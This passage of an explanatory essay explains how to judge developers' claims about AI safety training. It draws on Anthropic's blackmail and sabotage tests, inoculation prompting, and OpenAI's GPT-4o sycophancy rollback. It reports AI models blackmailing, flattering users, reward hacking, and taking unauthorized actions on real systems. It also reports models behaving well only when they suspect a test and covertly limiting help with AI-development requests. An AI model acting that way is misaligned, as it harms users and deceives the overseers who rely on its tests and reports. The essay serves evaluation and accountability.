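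People can also mistake a description of what a model does for a description of how developers trained it. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a staff talk with almost the same title as the o1 announcement, three contributors said o1 learned through reinforcement learning to break problems into smaller steps and correct its errors. A model can learn to work in steps even when only its final answer earns a reward, as R1-Zero did. But a listener who already believed the PRM theory could still take the talk as confirmation.

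Some staff remarks are more informative. The later Interconnects article quotes OpenAI as saying that a model trained with reinforcement learning to develop its own chains of thought could do better than one trained on chains written by people. This compares two methods, but it gives no figures and doesn't mention step rewards. In a question-and-answer session for developers, an OpenAI representative also said that o1 was "a model" and not "a system". The first Interconnects article reported this but suggested that it was incomplete, partly because o1 cost so much to use. Prices are a poor guide to methods, though, because they also reflect demand and profit margins. The later article's account, in which one model writes one long chain of thought, fits the remark better.

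Court filings can be more reliable than interviews, since companies have to hand over internal documents and witnesses testify under oath. They can also reveal what no technical report would. In a copyright case that the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors brought against Meta, filings made public in January 2025 showed that employees had downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library, to use as training data. But lawyers ask for what matters to their case, which in copyright suits is the data. Whether a company used PPO or GRPO would rarely affect the outcome, and if it did, the company would probably ask the court to seal the answer as a trade secret.

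## Are reports about safety training harder to read?

Most of the methods discussed so far are meant to make models better at mathematics, programming or following instructions. Developers also train models to be honest and to avoid doing harm, and their reports about this work are generally harder to interpret because no program can check whether a model is honest the way it can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Developers have to measure something related instead, such as how users rate the model's answers or how it behaves in staged situations.

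These proxies mostly count failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", but notes that benchmarks can quantify common failures, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). In that project, Claude trained other models on ten kinds of failure and improved the target scores on public benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. If scores are this easy to improve, a reader who learns that a safety method raised one still needs to know whether behaviour improved outside the benchmark.

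Safety also depends on rare cases. A model that solves 95% of mathematics problems is useful, but a model is not safe if it resorts to blackmail in 5% of the cases where it has the opportunity. Even a perfect test score can miss rare failures. A model that misbehaves 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a failure, yet it would misbehave about 3,000 times over a million similar tasks.

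Capability benchmarks can mislead too. The Tülu 3 team's synthetic data raised the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, but not on a new test of the same skill. But users soon notice if a model ignores their instructions, whereas they may never notice if it deceives them.

### Training on the test

Anthropic has published an unusually clear example of a safety method that improved a test score but little else. In 2025, the company released tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal unethically. In one test, the model learns that the person about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail them.

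*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this behaviour, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers first generated scenarios similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

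Next they generated better transcripts by adding instructions, such as to act openly and within established rules, which they removed before training. In these transcripts, the model's responses tended to include ethical reasons for refusing, instead of simply ignoring the unethical option. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

A developer who looked only at the test results could have truthfully announced a 95% reduction, even though training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

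Anthropic had used such scenarios to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Sonnet 4.5 may also have scored low because it recognized the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on studying models' inner workings, discusses Anthropic's finding that the model could recognize the company's misalignment tests as tests. An outsider could not tell from the score alone whether the model had become better behaved, had learned to pass this particular test, or had recognized that it was being tested.

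A less direct method worked better. The team trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. With about one twenty-eighth of the data, this matched the best result from the test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in an automated audit. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 19%. A developer who copied the idea from a one-line summary could easily have left out this step and concluded that the method doesn't work.

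Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied the techniques in their post to every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. Anthropic also improved its training data and rewards in other ways over the same period, so the post's experiments are better evidence of how much the techniques help than the improvements in production models are. Those experiments mostly used smaller models, though. The researchers do not claim that the techniques would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that.

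As with MiniMax's account of clip-higher, the negative finding appeared only once the developer had something better to report.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier assessment on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalize better than others. Lindsey's assessment is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is more credible because it doesn't help Anthropic sell its models. However, Lindsey's team has some interest in stressing the problem, since it develops tools to investigate it.

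### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to train a model on flawed data or with a flawed reward, and the model may learn more than they intended. For example, a model trained to write insecure code can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting is an easy but counterintuitive remedy in which the developer instructs the model during training to misbehave.

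In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on code that cheats, but changed the prompts to request code that works only on the provided test cases. Training on such code would normally teach a model to cheat. When the prompt asks for cheating, the model is only following instructions, so training is less likely to change its behaviour in general. The developer then leaves out the request when people use the model.

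The technique prevented models from learning the bad behaviour and didn't reduce their abilities much. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training also tended to protect better against it. In a post about the work, Anthropic adds that this relationship is noisy, which could make it hard to pick a good prompt in advance. The post also says that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

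Anthropic also tested the technique on reward hacking that arises naturally in training. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a research note by one of the people who introduced the technique, says Anthropic showed that inoculation can stop such hacking from leading to wider misalignment. This result is stronger evidence than a report of adoption alone.

According to the same note, its author had wanted the original paper to include results on a dataset of realistic reward hacks, but none of the prompts tried at that stage cleanly reduced misalignment. Readers of the paper saw the technique succeed on simpler tasks and had no way of knowing about the attempts on the harder one.

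Later experiments showed that inoculation can also hide misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes eight GPT-4.1 models, each fine-tuned on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They showed misalignment under various system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), including a benign one. Misbehaviour under the original instruction is weak evidence of misalignment by itself, because that instruction asks for malice, so the researchers compared the models with the original GPT-4.1 and with versions trained on secure code.

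Something in a user's prompt could resemble the training instruction and bring the bad behaviour back. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a test for this on three open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers evaluate each version once without a system prompt and once with the training instruction restored. They also train one version to respond as if the restored instruction were absent. A developer that ran only the evaluation without a system prompt could honestly report that inoculation had removed the misalignment, when it had only made the misalignment depend on the prompt.

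### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

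Changes that look harmless when tested separately can cause a problem together. Suppose the primary reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 3 points, and each of two changes reduces that lead by 2. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 1 point, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 1.

The release tests relied on similar proxies. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test, the small group of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the measurements over the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

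OpenAI's rollback shows that the update failed, but not that rewarding a model for good user ratings always fails. Returning to an earlier model removed all the changes at once, and OpenAI published no ablation to separate their effects. The company still describes user ratings as often useful.

In response, OpenAI said it would change its release process by adding sycophancy tests, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and blocking a launch over behaviour problems even if A/B tests look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, which it had not done this time. Its earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to refine training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

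Without a public outcry, OpenAI probably would not have published such a detailed account of the problem, though it might still have fixed it, since it was monitoring usage and user feedback after the release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints before the rollback. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem, and criticized OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin". OpenAI published the fuller account three days after that statement. If users hadn't noticed anything, OpenAI could have replaced the model as quietly as it had released it, and outsiders would not know that the new reward had contributed to a failure.

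### Publicity, law and the cost of failure

Developers have reasons to announce a safety method that don't apply to a new way of normalizing rewards. The announcement can reassure customers, governments and regulators that the developer takes risks seriously, and if someone sues, the developer can cite the method as a sign of reasonable care. A developer could also be reluctant to admit that a method failed, because the other side could quote the admission in court. These incentives make reports of success more common, whether or not the methods work.

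Publicity can also affect the choice of test. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A vivid test can still be a good one. But a fix for a famous failure makes news even if it changes little else, so readers have particular reason to check what else improved.

Public reaction can also lead a developer to change a safety measure that works. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 disclosed that the models would limit their help with some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic said in a statement that Willison quotes that it would make the safeguard visible, and it apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". The reversal isn't evidence about whether the hidden version worked.

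But safety failures also hurt developers, which gives them a reason to choose methods that work. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a product update and explain itself publicly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the company has made many safety decisions that hurt it commercially, including strong safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. If a developer adopts an expensive safety method with no commercial benefit, that is good evidence that it believes the method works, though the belief may be wrong.

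A developer with a strong motive to fix a problem may still fail to fix it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems or took other unauthorized actions online during security tests. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both alignment problems in earlier system cards.

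The cost argument is also weaker when customers don't object to a failure. The people in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic model, so the commercial signal favored it until the wider public saw it. A developer may also lose little money from harm to people who aren't its customers, or from harm that nobody traces back to the model.

### Evidence to ask for

A reader should first ask whether the developer tested the method on situations unlike those used in training. Suppose that 30 of 100 safety methods improve behaviour broadly, while the other 70 at best teach the model to handle familiar tests. On a test that resembles the training data, 27 of the broad methods and 49 of the narrow ones raise the score, so only 36% of the 76 successes are broad improvements. On an unfamiliar test, the same 27 broad methods succeed but only seven narrow ones do, and the share rises to 79%.

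Other kinds of evidence rule out other explanations for a good score.

| Evidence | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| The same model trained with and without the method | Another change in the release caused the improvement |
| Tests under varied system prompts, including any used in training | The bad behaviour remains but needs a trigger |
| Rates of needless refusal and scores on ordinary tasks | The model is safer only because it does less |
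| Tests repeated after all later training | The effect wears off before release |
| The number of tests, as well as the failure rate | The tests were too few to catch a rare failure |
| Checks on whether the model recognized the tests | The model behaves well only when it suspects a test |

Checking whether a model suspects it is being tested is becoming harder. A developer can look for suspicion in the reasoning a model writes out, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore suspect a test without leaving any sign of it in the text.

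*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to put another model's internal activity into words, and a second to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is closer, the description must contain more information about the activity. Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

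It also matters who ran the tests. After the security incidents, Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An outside reviewer can check a developer's interpretation and look for failures the developer did not think to test for. Such a review is more informative if the reviewer can choose what to examine and can publish unfavourable results.
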